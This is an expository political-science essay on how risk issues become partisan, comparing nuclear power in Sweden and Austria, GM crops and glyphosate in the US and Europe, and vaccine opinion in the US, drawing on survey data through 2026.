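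The coalition collapsed over nuclear power in October 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following March, the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme agreed within days to a referendum, which the anti-nuclear movement had long demanded. The referendum, held in March 1980, offered three alternatives, none of which would keep nuclear power permanently. Alternative 1, backed by the Conservatives, and Alternative 2, backed by the Social Democrats and Liberals, would allow more reactors before an eventual phase-out. Alternative 3, backed by the Centre, the Communists and the Christian Democrats, would stop the expansion and close the existing reactors within ten years. The first two alternatives together won 58 percent and the third 38.7 percent, and the Riksdag then decided to close every reactor by 2010.

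About three-quarters of voters chose an alternative that their own party supported. The figure was 90 percent among Centre and Communist supporters but only 45 percent among Liberals. Most voters already agreed with their party before the campaign, so the people who did not are more revealing. Researchers identified them through a panel study, interviewing the same people at the 1979 election and again around the referendum. Among those who stuck with one party throughout, 93 percent of people who had agreed with it in 1979 voted its way, as did 80 percent of those who had held no view and 51 percent of those who had held the opposite view.

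In their account of the campaign, Holmberg and Hedberg write that about four in five of the people who changed their minds moved to their own party's view. The share in their panel table is 71 percent, still far above the 33 percent they would expect if people had changed parties and opinions at random. From 1976 to 1979, the share was 62 percent.

These shares include people who had changed party instead of opinion, and the panels give a rough measure of how often that happened. Of the people who disagreed with their party on nuclear power in 1979, about 45 percent had changed their view by the referendum, and only 10 percent had moved to another group of parties. The pattern was almost the same in the panels that began in 1976 and 1985. In Sweden, unlike in the American abortion debate, sorting happened mainly because people adopted their party's position.

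A regression on the referendum data supports the same conclusion. Party sympathy affected how people voted even after the researchers controlled for gender, occupation, views on economic growth and the environment, and judgements of nuclear risk. Risk judgements had a larger effect than party. The researchers argue that party also shaped those judgements, though data from a single period cannot prove this.

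### How long the effect lasted

After the campaign, the parties turned to other subjects, and much of the support they had built for nuclear power disappeared. The balance of opinion among Social Democrats fell from +28 in 1980 to +7 in 1982. A majority of the people who turned against nuclear power after the referendum were Social Democrats who had opposed it in 1979, voted for Alternative 2 out of loyalty, and then returned to their old view. The balance also fell by 36 points among Liberal voters and 27 points among Conservative voters.

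Centre voters hardly moved, from -68 to -65. Parties seem to have found it easier to reinforce people's fears than to talk them out of them. That, along with its timing, may help explain why the Centre's early warning had a lasting effect.

The parties' hold on voters' opinions also weakened over the following decades. Holmberg and Hedberg's index runs from -1, if every possible change of opinion went away from the position of the voter's party, to +1, if every one went towards it. The index was +0.38 for 1976 to 1979 and averaged +0.03 between 1982 and 2006. Excluding people who changed party, the figures were +0.22 and zero. By the early 2000s over 30 percent of Swedes disagreed with their own party about nuclear power, compared with 16 percent at the referendum. Members of the Riksdag were by then following the public. From 1985 onwards they were always more hostile to nuclear power than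 voters were, but they slowly moved towards the voters' position.

Nuclear accidents shifted Swedish opinion but did not realign the parties. Three Mile Island raised opposition by 5 to 10 percentage points, mostly among Social Democrats, but the increase had disappeared by the September election. Chernobyl, in 1986, raised it by 10 to 20 points. Soon afterwards, 75 percent of Swedes wanted to phase out nuclear power in the long run, as did 63 percent of Conservatives. Most of the effect disappeared within a year, though traces remained in some surveys two years later. But the accident brought the issue back into politics and reopened the dispute over when to start closing reactors.

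The effect of the 2011 Fukushima accident is harder to judge. In the first polls, support for a phase-out jumped by about 20 points, but within two months the increase had shrunk to 5. The share of Swedes who wanted to abandon nuclear power then rose gradually, from 44 percent that autumn to 58 percent in 2017, as Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman report in *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (2025). Because this rise lasted six years, its causes were probably domestic.

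### Austria's unopened plant

Austria had one nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, west of Vienna. The conservative People's Party was in government when the project took shape in the late 1960s, and the Socialists under Chancellor Bruno Kreisky built the plant in the 1970s. Both parties supported it, as did the unions and the employers. In 1976 the government began a series of public debates to reassure people, but the debates gave the plant's critics a new audience.

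In 1977 the People's Party dropped its support. Kreisky did not want to open the plant with only his own party's votes, so he put the question to a referendum and hinted that he might resign if he lost. On 5 November 1978 voters rejected the plant by 50.5 percent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. Kreisky stayed on and won an absolute majority the next year.

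The political scientist Wolfgang Müller, in a 2017 chapter on Austria's rejection of nuclear energy, called it a "party competition accident". Neither large party set out to abolish nuclear power. The Socialists wanted to open the plant, and the People's Party wanted to cause trouble for the popular chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. Some conservatives who did not oppose reactors voted no because they hoped Kreisky would leave office. The margin was so narrow that a few of these votes were enough to decide the result.

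Müller also argues that the parties were responding to public opinion. Doubts about the plant had spread among Austrians before the People's Party changed its position, and the party saw that it could gain from them. This is nearly the opposite of Holmberg and Hedberg's account of Sweden in 1975, in which voters who had held similar views divided after their leaders did. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Swedish opinion as a whole had also turned against reactors by January 1975, before the last of the parties had taken a firm position. In both countries leaders reacted to general unease, and their choices determined which parties' voters came to support nuclear power and which came to oppose it.

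Austria also shows that a party can raise a risk early without becoming identified with it. The People's Party was a half-hearted opponent of nuclear power, and its business wing had wanted the plant built. After Chernobyl all the parties came to oppose nuclear power, and a constitutional law confirmed the ban in 1999. Because every party now shared the concern, it no longer set any of them apart, and the 1978 outcome outlasted the partisan division.

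### Communists on both sides

France is further evidence that the left was not bound to oppose reactors. The Swedish Communists opposed them from the mid-1970s, but the French Communist Party supported them, as did its allies in the main union at the state electricity company. The French Socialists had called for a pause in construction while in opposition. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, they cancelled a disputed plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, held a debate in parliament and went on building most of the others. Jobs and state ownership in the French industry may have outweighed any general suspicion of big technology on the left.

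Jasper's comparison of France, Sweden and the United States divides energy policymakers into three kinds: enthusiasts for technology, people who weighed costs against benefits, and moralists who judged the matter by principle. Each outlook had followers on the left and on the right. The countries differed in who controlled the decision when the oil crisis came. In France, enthusiasts in the state company and the ministries kept control, and the parties had little room to compete. In Sweden, the parties took the decision away from officials and argued about it in moral terms. On this reading, a party can come to own a risk only if politicians take control of the question while it is still open. Neither path dependence nor intrinsic fit includes this condition.

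### Sweden drifts towards left and right

The Swedish pattern of 1975 cut across the usual left-right division, but this later changed. At the time of the referendum, the correlation between Swedes' opinions on nuclear power and where they placed themselves on the left-right scale was about zero, on a scale from -1 to 1 where zero means no link. Holmberg and Hedberg put it at -0.13 in 1986, -0.20 in 1988 and -0.28 in 2004, where a negative figure means that people further to the right were more favourable to nuclear power.

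The annual surveys of the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg continue the series with a question about how much Sweden should invest in each source of energy. The institute's report on Swedish opinion about energy, *Svenska folkets åsikter om olika energikällor 1999–2025* (2026), gives a correlation for nuclear power of -0.30 in 1999 and between -0.25 and -0.31 for the next decade. The correlation then strengthened unevenly, to -0.49 in 2024 and -0.47 in 2025. In 1999, 3 percent of people clearly on the left and 22 percent of people clearly on the right wanted more investment in nuclear power. By 2025 support had risen to 12 and 75 percent respectively, and the gap between the two groups had grown from 19 points to 63.

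Party has also become a better guide to opinion since 1985. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the link between the two was 0.49 at the referendum, 0.37 in 1985 and 0.51 in 2025. The survey question has changed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But nuclear power appears to divide Swedish parties about as sharply as it did at the height of the conflict, and now along the usual left-right line.

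A supporter of intrinsic fit would say that the Centre's intervention in 1973 diverted the issue from its natural course for thirty years. Some of the evidence supports this. Christian Democratic voters had moved to the pro-nuclear side by 2000 on any of the usual survey questions, but their party supported the phase-out until 2009, so they can hardly have been following its leaders. Whether Liberal voters moved before their leaders depends on the survey question. Most called themselves supporters of nuclear power from 1988, before their leaders abandoned the 2010 deadline. But among those with a view on its long-term use, a majority turned against a phase-out only in 2002, well after the leaders had.

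Coalition politics explains the drift at least as well. The Conservatives had never really accepted the phase-out. Before the 2006 election they formed an alliance with the Liberals, the Centre and the Christian Democrats. The four parties needed a common policy and agreed to close no reactors in the next four years. In 2009 they agreed to allow up to ten new reactors to replace the old ones. The Riksdag abolished the phase-out the next year, with the Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party (the former Communists) voting against. The Greens, founded after the referendum, had meanwhile given anti-nuclear voters a party to support in the opposing bloc. The correlation between views on nuclear power and left-right position began to strengthen again in 2010, when the two blocs had taken opposing positions on it.

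Opinion on other energy sources also became more divided between left and right. The correlation between left-right placement and opinion on wind power, which runs in the opposite direction to that for nuclear power, rose from 0.17 in 1999 to 0.36 in 2025. For solar power it rose from 0.09 to 0.24. Swedes have come to associate energy sources with one political camp or the other, and people who like reactors for being Swedish, industrial or unfashionable among environmentalists may be taking a side in that wider dispute. If so, the left-right divide over nuclear power owes as much to these political associations as to reactors themselves.

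Support for the long-term use of nuclear power also rose in both camps in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and electricity prices soared. It went from 22 to 34 percent on the left and from 63 to 78 percent on the right, according to Axelsson and colleagues. Such a shock can increase a whole country's support for a technology without much changing the gap between left and right.

### The 2026 election

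The election of 13 September 2026 tested the new pattern. The centre-right government of Ulf Kristersson, leader of the Moderates, had passed a law to help finance new reactors, and in June it agreed to take a 60 percent stake in a project to build three small reactors near the Ringhals plant on the west coast. Two weeks before the vote, S&P Global's *Swedish elections could trim nuclear ambitions as left-wing challengers lead* (2026) described the opposition parties' positions. The Left and the Greens rejected new nuclear power entirely. The Social Democrats did not object to the Ringhals project. The Centre, which had accepted new reactors in principle since 2009, opposed state money for them.

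During the campaign, the Centre had promised to support a government led by the Social Democrats. Those two parties, the Greens and the Left won 176 of the 349 seats, three more than the parties behind Kristersson, but could not agree on a government in more than two months of talks. On 29 November the Centre changed sides and signed an agreement with the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) quotes the agreement as stating that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue". The Riksdag approved Kristersson on 30 November. The Centre's leader became deputy prime minister. The new cabinet's programme includes more nuclear capacity, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).

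Lorentz Tovatt, a former Green member of the Riksdag, had read a leaked version of the deal a few days earlier. In *Sveket vid högersvängen* ("The betrayal at the right turn"), Tovatt (2026) called the deal a historic betrayal and its sentence on reactors explosive for the Centre. The party had given up its opposition to new reactors long before, and its new concession was over public money. But the complaint shows that the Centre still had much of its old reputation 53 years after it broke with the other parties.

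The Centre's voters have moved part of the way toward supporting nuclear power. In 2024, 44 percent of them wanted to use it in the long term, compared with 40 percent of Social Democrats and 75 percent of Moderates. When the SOM Institute asked in 2025 about investing more in nuclear power, 16 percent of Centre supporters and 21 percent of Social Democrats were in favour. These samples include few Centre supporters, so gaps of four or five points mean little, and the two groups are about as close as they were in 1974. The Centre's leaders have joined a government that is building reactors, although most of their voters had not asked for this. In 1975, voters in that position followed their leaders within months. Whether they will do so again depends on how much influence the parties still have over their voters.

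## Genetically modified crops, 1994 to 2026

Swedish voters divided over nuclear power soon after their party leaders did, but American voters never divided by party over genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species. Campaigners on the left attacked GM crops before most people had heard of them, and Democratic politicians later sponsored most of the state bills against them. If the first people to take a visible position decide which party's voters will worry, Democrats should have become much more worried than Republicans.

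### The first campaigns

In 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle, a Republican, announced that the Food and Drug Administration would treat GM foods much like other foods and would not require special labels. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had opposed genetic engineering since the 1970s, responded by starting the Pure Food Campaign and persuaded hundreds of chefs to promise a boycott. The first GM food to reach American shops, a slow-ripening tomato called the Flavr Savr, arrived in 1994. Two years later the chemical company Monsanto began selling soybeans that survive its weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, so farmers could spray a whole field. GM varieties are now planted on more than nine-tenths of American soybean and maize acreage.

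The Clinton administration kept Quayle's policy and promoted the crops abroad, so opponents had no ally at the top of either party. Most came from environmental and consumer groups such as Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Center for Food Safety. They objected to a few large companies owning seed patents and to regulators who seemed too close to those companies, much as opponents of reactors had objected to utilities and the Atomic Energy Commission. Intrinsic fit therefore predicts, like the first-mover theory, that Democrats would worry more.

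The campaigners had one early success. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture proposed rules that could have let farmers sell GM food as organic. More than 200,000 people wrote to the department, mostly to object, and it decided to keep GM food out of the organic label. Shoppers who disliked GM food could then avoid it by buying organic.

### The labelling fights

By 2012 the campaigners were concentrating on labels, which most of the public wanted. Their California ballot measure, Proposition 37, would have required labels on many GM foods. The state's Democratic Party endorsed it and its Republican Party opposed it, according to a Politico article that the political scientist Andrew Gelman quotes in *Public opinion isn’t always as polarized as you think*. According to the same article, Democrats made up the great majority of sponsors of anti-GM bills in state legislatures.

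Early polls showed more than 60 percent of Californians in favour. Monsanto, other seed companies and food manufacturers then spent about $46 million against the measure, roughly five times what its supporters raised, and voters rejected it by 51 percent to 49. It did best in liberal coastal counties and badly in the farming counties of the Central Valley. The farming counties are also more Republican, so the results cannot show how much of the opposition came from party loyalty and how much from farmers' interests. Voters in Washington State narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2013, and one in Oregon lost by fewer than a thousand votes in 2014.

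State legislators were less divided than California's two parties. In 2014 Vermont passed the first labelling law that did not depend on other states acting, by 28 votes to 2 in its Senate and 114 to 30 in its House. Governor Peter Shumlin, a Democrat, signed it, but most Republican senators must have voted for it too. Maine's Republican governor, Paul LePage, signed a labelling law the same year, although it would take effect only if nearby states passed their own.

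Food companies did not want to print different labels for different states, so they asked Congress to intervene. In July 2015 the House passed a bill by Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, that would have kept labels voluntary and overridden state labelling laws. The vote was 275 to 150, with 45 Democrats in favour and 12 Republicans against. A rival bill by Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator from California, would have made labels compulsory. Most of its sponsors were Democrats, but Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, joined them because her state's fishing industry feared competition from GM salmon.

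The Senate rejected a bill like Pompeo's in March 2016. Pat Roberts of Kansas, the Republican chairman of its Agriculture Committee, then made a deal with the committee's senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. Their compromise requires companies to disclose GM ingredients, but lets them use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. President Obama signed it that July, cancelling Vermont's law after four weeks in force. This last big national vote on GM food split the Democrats instead of setting one party against the other. Stabenow and other Democrats from farming states voted for the compromise, while Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who was finishing his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, fought it.

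### Voters of both parties gave the same answers

Pollsters found almost no partisan gap in these years. The earliest figures come from the 2006 General Social Survey, a large academic survey of Americans, which Khan (2013) tabulated by ideology in *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* Research & Development World reported an AP-GfK poll on GM food labels from the end of 2014. The most detailed study is Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*, based on interviews with 1,480 adults in 2016. The figures below are percentages.

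| Year | Answer | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Will not eat GM food | 30 | 31 | Khan |
| 2014 | Favour GM labels | 71 | 64 | Research & Development World |
| 2016 | GM foods are worse for health | 40 | 39 | Pew Research Center |
| 2016 | Care a great deal about the issue | 16 | 16 | Pew Research Center |

Only the question about labels showed a noticeable gap between the parties, and majorities of both gave the same answer. Another Pew survey, published in 2015, found no significant difference by party or ideology on whether GM foods are safe to eat.

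Dan Kahan, who studies risk perception at Yale Law School, argued in 2015 on his blog, Cultural Cognition, that poll answers like these are noise, because ordinary Americans eat GM foods in huge quantities but have no opinion on them. In his own data, people with a better grasp of science saw slightly less risk in GM foods, whether they leaned left or right, but this explained less than 2 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Even after he added every other personal trait he could think of, he could explain very little of it.

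Kahan is probably right about most people, but Pew identified a minority with real opinions. Of the 16 percent who cared a great deal about GM foods, 75 percent thought them worse for health, compared with 17 percent of people who cared little or not at all. They also acted on their views. In the previous month, 74 percent had bought food labelled GMO-free, against 26 percent of those who cared little. In Zaller's model, attentive people should divide when they hear a partisan message, but this minority was the same size in both parties.

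The surveys did show other divisions. In *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*, an essay for the National Center for Science Education, Josh Rosenau reported that 38 percent of Americans who prayed daily would refuse GM food, compared with 18 percent of those who prayed less often. Among people who rejected evolution, 40 percent would refuse it, compared with 22 percent of those who accepted evolution. Rosenau suggests that GM food offends a sense of purity that many religious conservatives share. Kahan has questioned explanations based on disgust, because scores on a standard disgust questionnaire also predict fear of carjacking. Whatever the reason, unease about GM food is common in groups that usually vote Republican.

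A faint political pattern appears when surveys ask about the environment instead of health. The 2010 General Social Survey asked how dangerous GM crops were for the environment, and Kahan found a slight partisan effect in the answers that he had not expected. People on the right who had more confidence in scientists saw less danger. Some of the left's main complaints concern patents, pesticides and wildlife, so surveys about health may not detect a small gap. The divisions over climate change are much larger than any in these data.

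### Why the voters did not divide

Few Americans were paying attention to GM crops, but that alone cannot explain why they did not divide by party. Many Swedes had no settled view on nuclear power in 1973 either, but they divided after their party leaders took sides and made energy a major issue.

No American presidential candidate did the same for GM food. Obama promised labels during his 2007 campaign but did not make them a priority, and as president he signed a labeling compromise that campaigners disliked. Hillary Clinton defended the technology at a biotechnology industry convention in 2014. Republican leaders also supported the crops, and they had no reason to attack Democrats over them because the Democrats in charge agreed. Voters who took cues from national leaders would have heard little partisan disagreement to follow.

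Farming interests help explain why the leaders kept quiet. Democrats in Congress from Michigan, Indiana, Minnesota and North Dakota represented growers who planted GM seed, and Obama's agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, was a former governor of Iowa who strongly supported biotechnology. The party could not back the activists without hurting its own members. Nuclear power employed relatively few people in most states, so many Democrats could oppose it with little political risk. Interests explain the party's position on GM crops better than its position on reactors, since the Democratic coalition included public power and labour unions in both 1956 and 1980.

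Some commentators on the left also attacked the anti-GM position. In 2012 *Slate*, a liberal magazine, published an article calling GM opponents the climate sceptics of the left. In January 2013 the British environmentalist Mark Lynas publicly apologised for helping to destroy GM crops in the 1990s. In 2015 the *Slate* writer William Saletan accused opponents of waging "a leftist war on science". Khan predicted in 2013 that such criticism would work, because liberals would learn from it that opposing GM food was not the liberal position.

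The prediction is plausible but unlikely to be the full explanation, because liberals and conservatives had already given the same answers in 2006, several years before most of these attacks. The critics also did not win over the public. The share of Americans who thought GM foods were worse for health rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 51 percent in October 2019, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). The critics may have discouraged Democratic politicians from adopting the issue, which would matter more than changing voters' minds.

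Shoppers could also act on their fears by buying different food, which gave them less reason to ask a political party for help. Anyone with enough money could buy organic food, and companies had begun selling food with a voluntary "non-GMO" label before the big ballot fights. People worried about nuclear power had no similar option, because they couldn't choose to buy electricity from a grid without reactors.

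Kahan has noted that several interest groups have tried and failed to make GM food as divisive in America as nuclear power or climate change. Their failure limits how much the first-mover theory can explain. The early speakers were activists, and ordinary voters would not have linked their message to a party. Even the California Democratic Party's official endorsement of one state ballot measure did not make the issue divisive nationally.

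### Europe's wider coalition

The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Many Europeans had just learned not to trust official assurances about food. Greenpeace tried to stop the ships. In France, members of the Confédération paysanne, a union of small farmers led by José Bové, tore up GM plants. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition in 1997 to keep GM crops and food out of their country. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops or foods.

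Unlike large American growers, small European farmers expected little benefit from GM seed and feared competition from cheap imports, so they could oppose it alongside Greens who disliked big business and pesticides. Nationalists could join them by presenting the seeds as an American product that foreign companies were forcing on local farms.

In Hungary, this coalition included both Socialists and nationalists. A Socialist-led government banned the cultivation of a GM maize in January 2005. Hungary produced a lot of maize seed, and its growers could sell to customers who wanted seed without GM traits. In 2011 the nationalist party Fidesz, under Viktor Orbán, wrote a new constitution that promises to protect health partly through "an agriculture free of genetically modified organisms". Greens elsewhere in Europe wanted the same thing for different reasons. When the EU let its members opt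 out of growing GM crops in 2015, governments of both left and right did so, seventeen for their whole territory and two for part of it.

It is harder to establish whether European voters divide by left and right over GM food. Kahan wrote that it splits Europeans with opposing cultural outlooks, but Gelman looked for European data by party and found none. Worry may have declined. In 2010, 66 percent of Europeans were very or fairly worried about GM organisms in food, and in 2019, 27 percent of those who had heard about food safety issues named GM ingredients among their main concerns. These questions differ too much to measure any decline. Confidence was still low in Pew's 2020 international survey. The median share calling GM foods safe across the countries covered was 13 percent, and the highest, in Australia, was 31 percent, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists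 high globally, Pew survey finds* (2020).

European politicians are now deciding how to regulate gene editing, a newer technology that can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene. In February 2024 the European Parliament voted 307 to 263, with 41 abstentions, for a plan to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules. Most of the votes in favour came from the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group, joined by many national conservatives. The Greens and the Left group voted mainly against, and the Social Democrats split. This was closer to an ordinary left-right division than anything in the earlier fight over GM crops.

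The old coalition survived among governments. Hungary, still under Orbán, and Austria opposed the plan when ministers negotiated it. Parliament and the other governments nevertheless reached a deal in December 2025, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. Under the terms reported in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants with a few changes that could have arisen through ordinary breeding will count as conventional crops. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the strict GM rules, as will all plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. A gene-edited soybean that tolerates weedkiller, as Monsanto's does, will therefore not count as conventional.

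Jessica Polfjärd, the Swedish Moderate who led the law through Parliament, called the vote a historic victory for Europe's farmers. Thirty farming and food organisations also welcomed it, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The dispute is partly over names. Opponents call the plants "new GMOs" to link them to an existing fear. Belaud, writing for a French free-market site in *Le Parlement européen valide les nouvelles techniques génomiques* (2026), rejects the comparison with GMOs because no outside gene is involved.

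### Glyphosate and the Make America Healthy Again movement

In the United States, criticism of GM farming gained a following on the right after 2024 through Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), a movement led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who left the Democrats, backed Trump in 2024 and became health secretary. Kennedy had earlier worked as a lawyer on cases against Monsanto, and has long said that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate in 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2017 that it was unlikely to cause cancer if people followed the label.

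Some of MAHA's campaigners came from the labelling fights. Zen Honeycutt founded Moms Across America after Proposition 37 failed and at first campaigned for GM labels. By 2026 she was calling for a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate. MAHA activists have concentrated on glyphosate, but a ban would also remove a main reason for planting most GM soybeans and much GM maize.

The Trump administration has mostly sided with farmers and manufacturers. It dropped draft language on pesticides from an August 2025 report on children's health, according to KSL's *'Make America Healthy Again' activists warn Trump could lose their support*. The manufacturers' lobby, CropLife America, called its campaign to influence the MAHA commission's findings its "most significant accomplishment" of the year, according to Malkan (2026), in *Pesticide lobby touts MAHA report rollback as its biggest win of 2025*. In December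 2025, activists drew up a petition to have Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, fired. Zeldin promised a formal MAHA agenda, but the agency had still not released one in July 2026, according to AP's *EPA promised a Make America Healthy Again agenda* (2026).

In February 2026 Trump signed an order that declared glyphosate essential to national defence and gave legal immunity to domestic producers who follow federal directives (Farm Policy News, *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production*, 2026). The Republican chairman of the House Agriculture Committee praised it. Ken Cook, a critic of the pesticide industry and president of the Environmental Working Group, said he could not imagine "a bigger middle finger to every MAHA mom". Kennedy defended the order, saying an overnight ban would destroy the American food system, but said he was not particularly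 happy with it.

In June the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for Monsanto, now owned by the German company Bayer, and overturned a Missouri jury's award to a man who blamed Roundup for his cancer. Trump then began promoting regenerative agriculture, which MAHA supporters favour, but Etzel (2026), in *Trump boosts MAHA-style farming after movement suffers Roundup loss*, doubted that this would satisfy them. Conservative writers joined the criticism. In the right-wing magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2026), in *Chemical Lobby Claims Major Victory After Trump Administration Guts MAHA Pesticide Strategy*, reached the same conclusion as the left for a conservative reason, treating the affair as a warning about concentrating power in Washington.

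After Republicans did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, MAHA influencers blamed low Republican turnout partly on Trump's pesticide policy, according to Etzel (2026), in *MAHA blames GOP defeat on Trump's broken promises on pesticides*. Polling gives this claim little support. When KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked voters who backed MAHA in April to choose their most important health priority, only 8 percent chose restricting pesticides, while 42 percent chose lowering the cost of health care. The Supreme Court's later ruling may have raised the pesticide figure, but it would have had to rise a long way to support the influencers' claim.

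Republicans and Democrats hold similar views of glyphosate itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,639 adults in April 2026, and 70 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats favoured banning it on American crops. Similar shares of each party, 51 and 53 percent, thought it caused cancer. Support for a ban was 72 percent among MAHA supporters and 70 percent among non-supporters. Trump had come out in favour of glyphosate two months earlier, but Republican voters had not followed him. Most had probably not noticed, since 82 percent of them had heard little or nothing about the chemical in recent months.

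Neither party had a clear reputation for handling the problem. When KFF asked voters which party they trusted more to keep food additives and pesticides safe, 31 percent chose the Democrats, 27 percent the Republicans, and 31 percent neither. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of pesticides.

MAHA itself, however, has become partisan. In the KFF poll, two-thirds of its supporters were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 21 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Among Democrats who knew of the movement, the share with a very positive view fell by 16 points between May and August 2025, while the share among Republicans hardly changed, according to AgroLatam's *Public Support Slips for MAHA Health Campaign*. Even so, Democrats have not become more favourable to the weedkiller that MAHA opposes.

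One survey hints at a partisan gap in the opposite direction from what the early activism would have suggested. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is* asked registered voters to name up to three groups they blamed most for unsafe food. Fifty-one percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats chose chemical and pharmaceutical companies. Because the question grouped pesticide makers with vaccine makers, Republican anger at drug companies could account for the whole difference.

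## Vaccines before Covid, 1990 to 2019

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was still a Democrat when he took up vaccines. In 2005 *Rolling Stone* and the online magazine *Salon*, both liberal, published an article in which he accused federal officials of hiding evidence that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, caused autism. *Salon* withdrew it in 2011. Some Hollywood actors and wealthy Californians shared his doubts. In surveys from the time, few people in either party thought vaccines unsafe, and those who did came from both ends of the political spectrum. Conservatives were already the most likely to object to compulsory vaccination. Many people came to remember distrust of vaccines as a habit of the left that the right took over during the pandemic, but the surveys do not support that memory.

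### Who doubted vaccines

The modern scare about vaccines and autism began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a faulty study in *The Lancet* linking autism to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The idea's main champion in Washington was Dan Burton, an Indiana Republican who chaired the House Committee on Government Reform and believed that vaccines had made his grandson autistic. In 2000 he began holding hearings on the question, and Wakefield testified.

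Burton's hearings came five years before Kennedy's article, but vaccine doubt did not become a Republican cause around 2000. Neither party adopted it, which suggests that the first prominent speaker did not determine which party would worry. During the 2008 presidential campaign, the Republican John McCain said there was strong evidence linking a preservative in vaccines to autism, and Barack Obama called the science inconclusive, so voters heard no clear partisan cue from either candidate.

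Parents who refused vaccines often lived near one another. Some were in liberal places such as Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Others belonged to religious communities, such as the Amish in Ohio, where an outbreak helped push American measles cases above 600 in 2014. Libertarians objected to state compulsion wherever they lived. All these groups were small. Kahan (2013) noted in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that national vaccination rates for measles, whooping cough and polio had been at or above 90 percent for over a decade.

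Some researchers have placed the anti-vaccine movement's strongest support on the left, because states that voted for Obama in 2012 had higher rates of non-medical exemptions from school vaccine rules. But state averages can mislead, since a state may vote Democratic while its Republicans claim most of the exemptions. A study of California schools found that the rate of personal belief exemptions was about 4.4 percentage points higher in highly Republican neighbourhoods than in highly Democratic ones.

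Morton, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Partisan differences in childhood measles vaccination and general refusals*, matched the health records of 46,924 children to the party registration of adults in their homes. Among children born from about 2005 onwards, those in Republican households were less likely to get a first MMR dose before their fourth birthday. A gap in recorded refusals of any vaccine appeared from about 2010. However, the researchers used party registration from 2024, or from 2018 in a check, so a parent who refused vaccines in 2006 and became a Republican ten years later would count as a Republican refuser in 2006. Some of the early gap may come from people who changed party.

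Opinion surveys also put the start of the division before Covid. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans called childhood vaccination extremely important. Jones and McDermott reviewed two decades of polls in *The Evolution and Polarization of Public Opinion on Vaccines* and concluded that attitudes were mostly apolitical until about 2008, when the parties began to diverge. A later panel study, *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026), describes scepticism in the early 2010s as either unrelated to party or slightly more common on the cultural left. The two studies disagree partly because surveys have asked about different things.

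### Safety and compulsion

In a February 2015 Pew Research Center survey of 1,003 adults, 89 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats said vaccines such as MMR were safe for healthy children. The parties differed more on whether the government should require childhood vaccination or leave the decision to parents. In August 2014, 76 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favoured a requirement, according to Pew's *Young adults more likely to say vaccinating kids should be a parental choice*. The parties had not differed on that question in 2009.

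McCoy (2018), in *The social characteristics of Americans opposed to vaccination*, compared two Pew surveys, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on whether they should be compulsory, controlling for education, income, race, age, sex and whether people had children. People at both ends of the political spectrum were about one and a half times as likely as moderates to think vaccines unsafe. On compulsion, very conservative people were 136 percent more likely than moderates to favour parental choice, while liberals were 44 percent less likely and very liberal people 13 percent less likely.

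These figures are less exact than they look. McCoy, a sociologist, used logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds, so "136 percent more likely" probably overstates the percentage difference. The safety result also rests on very few people. Only 8 percent of respondents, or about 80 in a sample of a thousand, thought vaccines unsafe, and most of them were not at the political extremes. It is safer to conclude that doubts about safety did not clearly belong to one political side than that extremism causes them.

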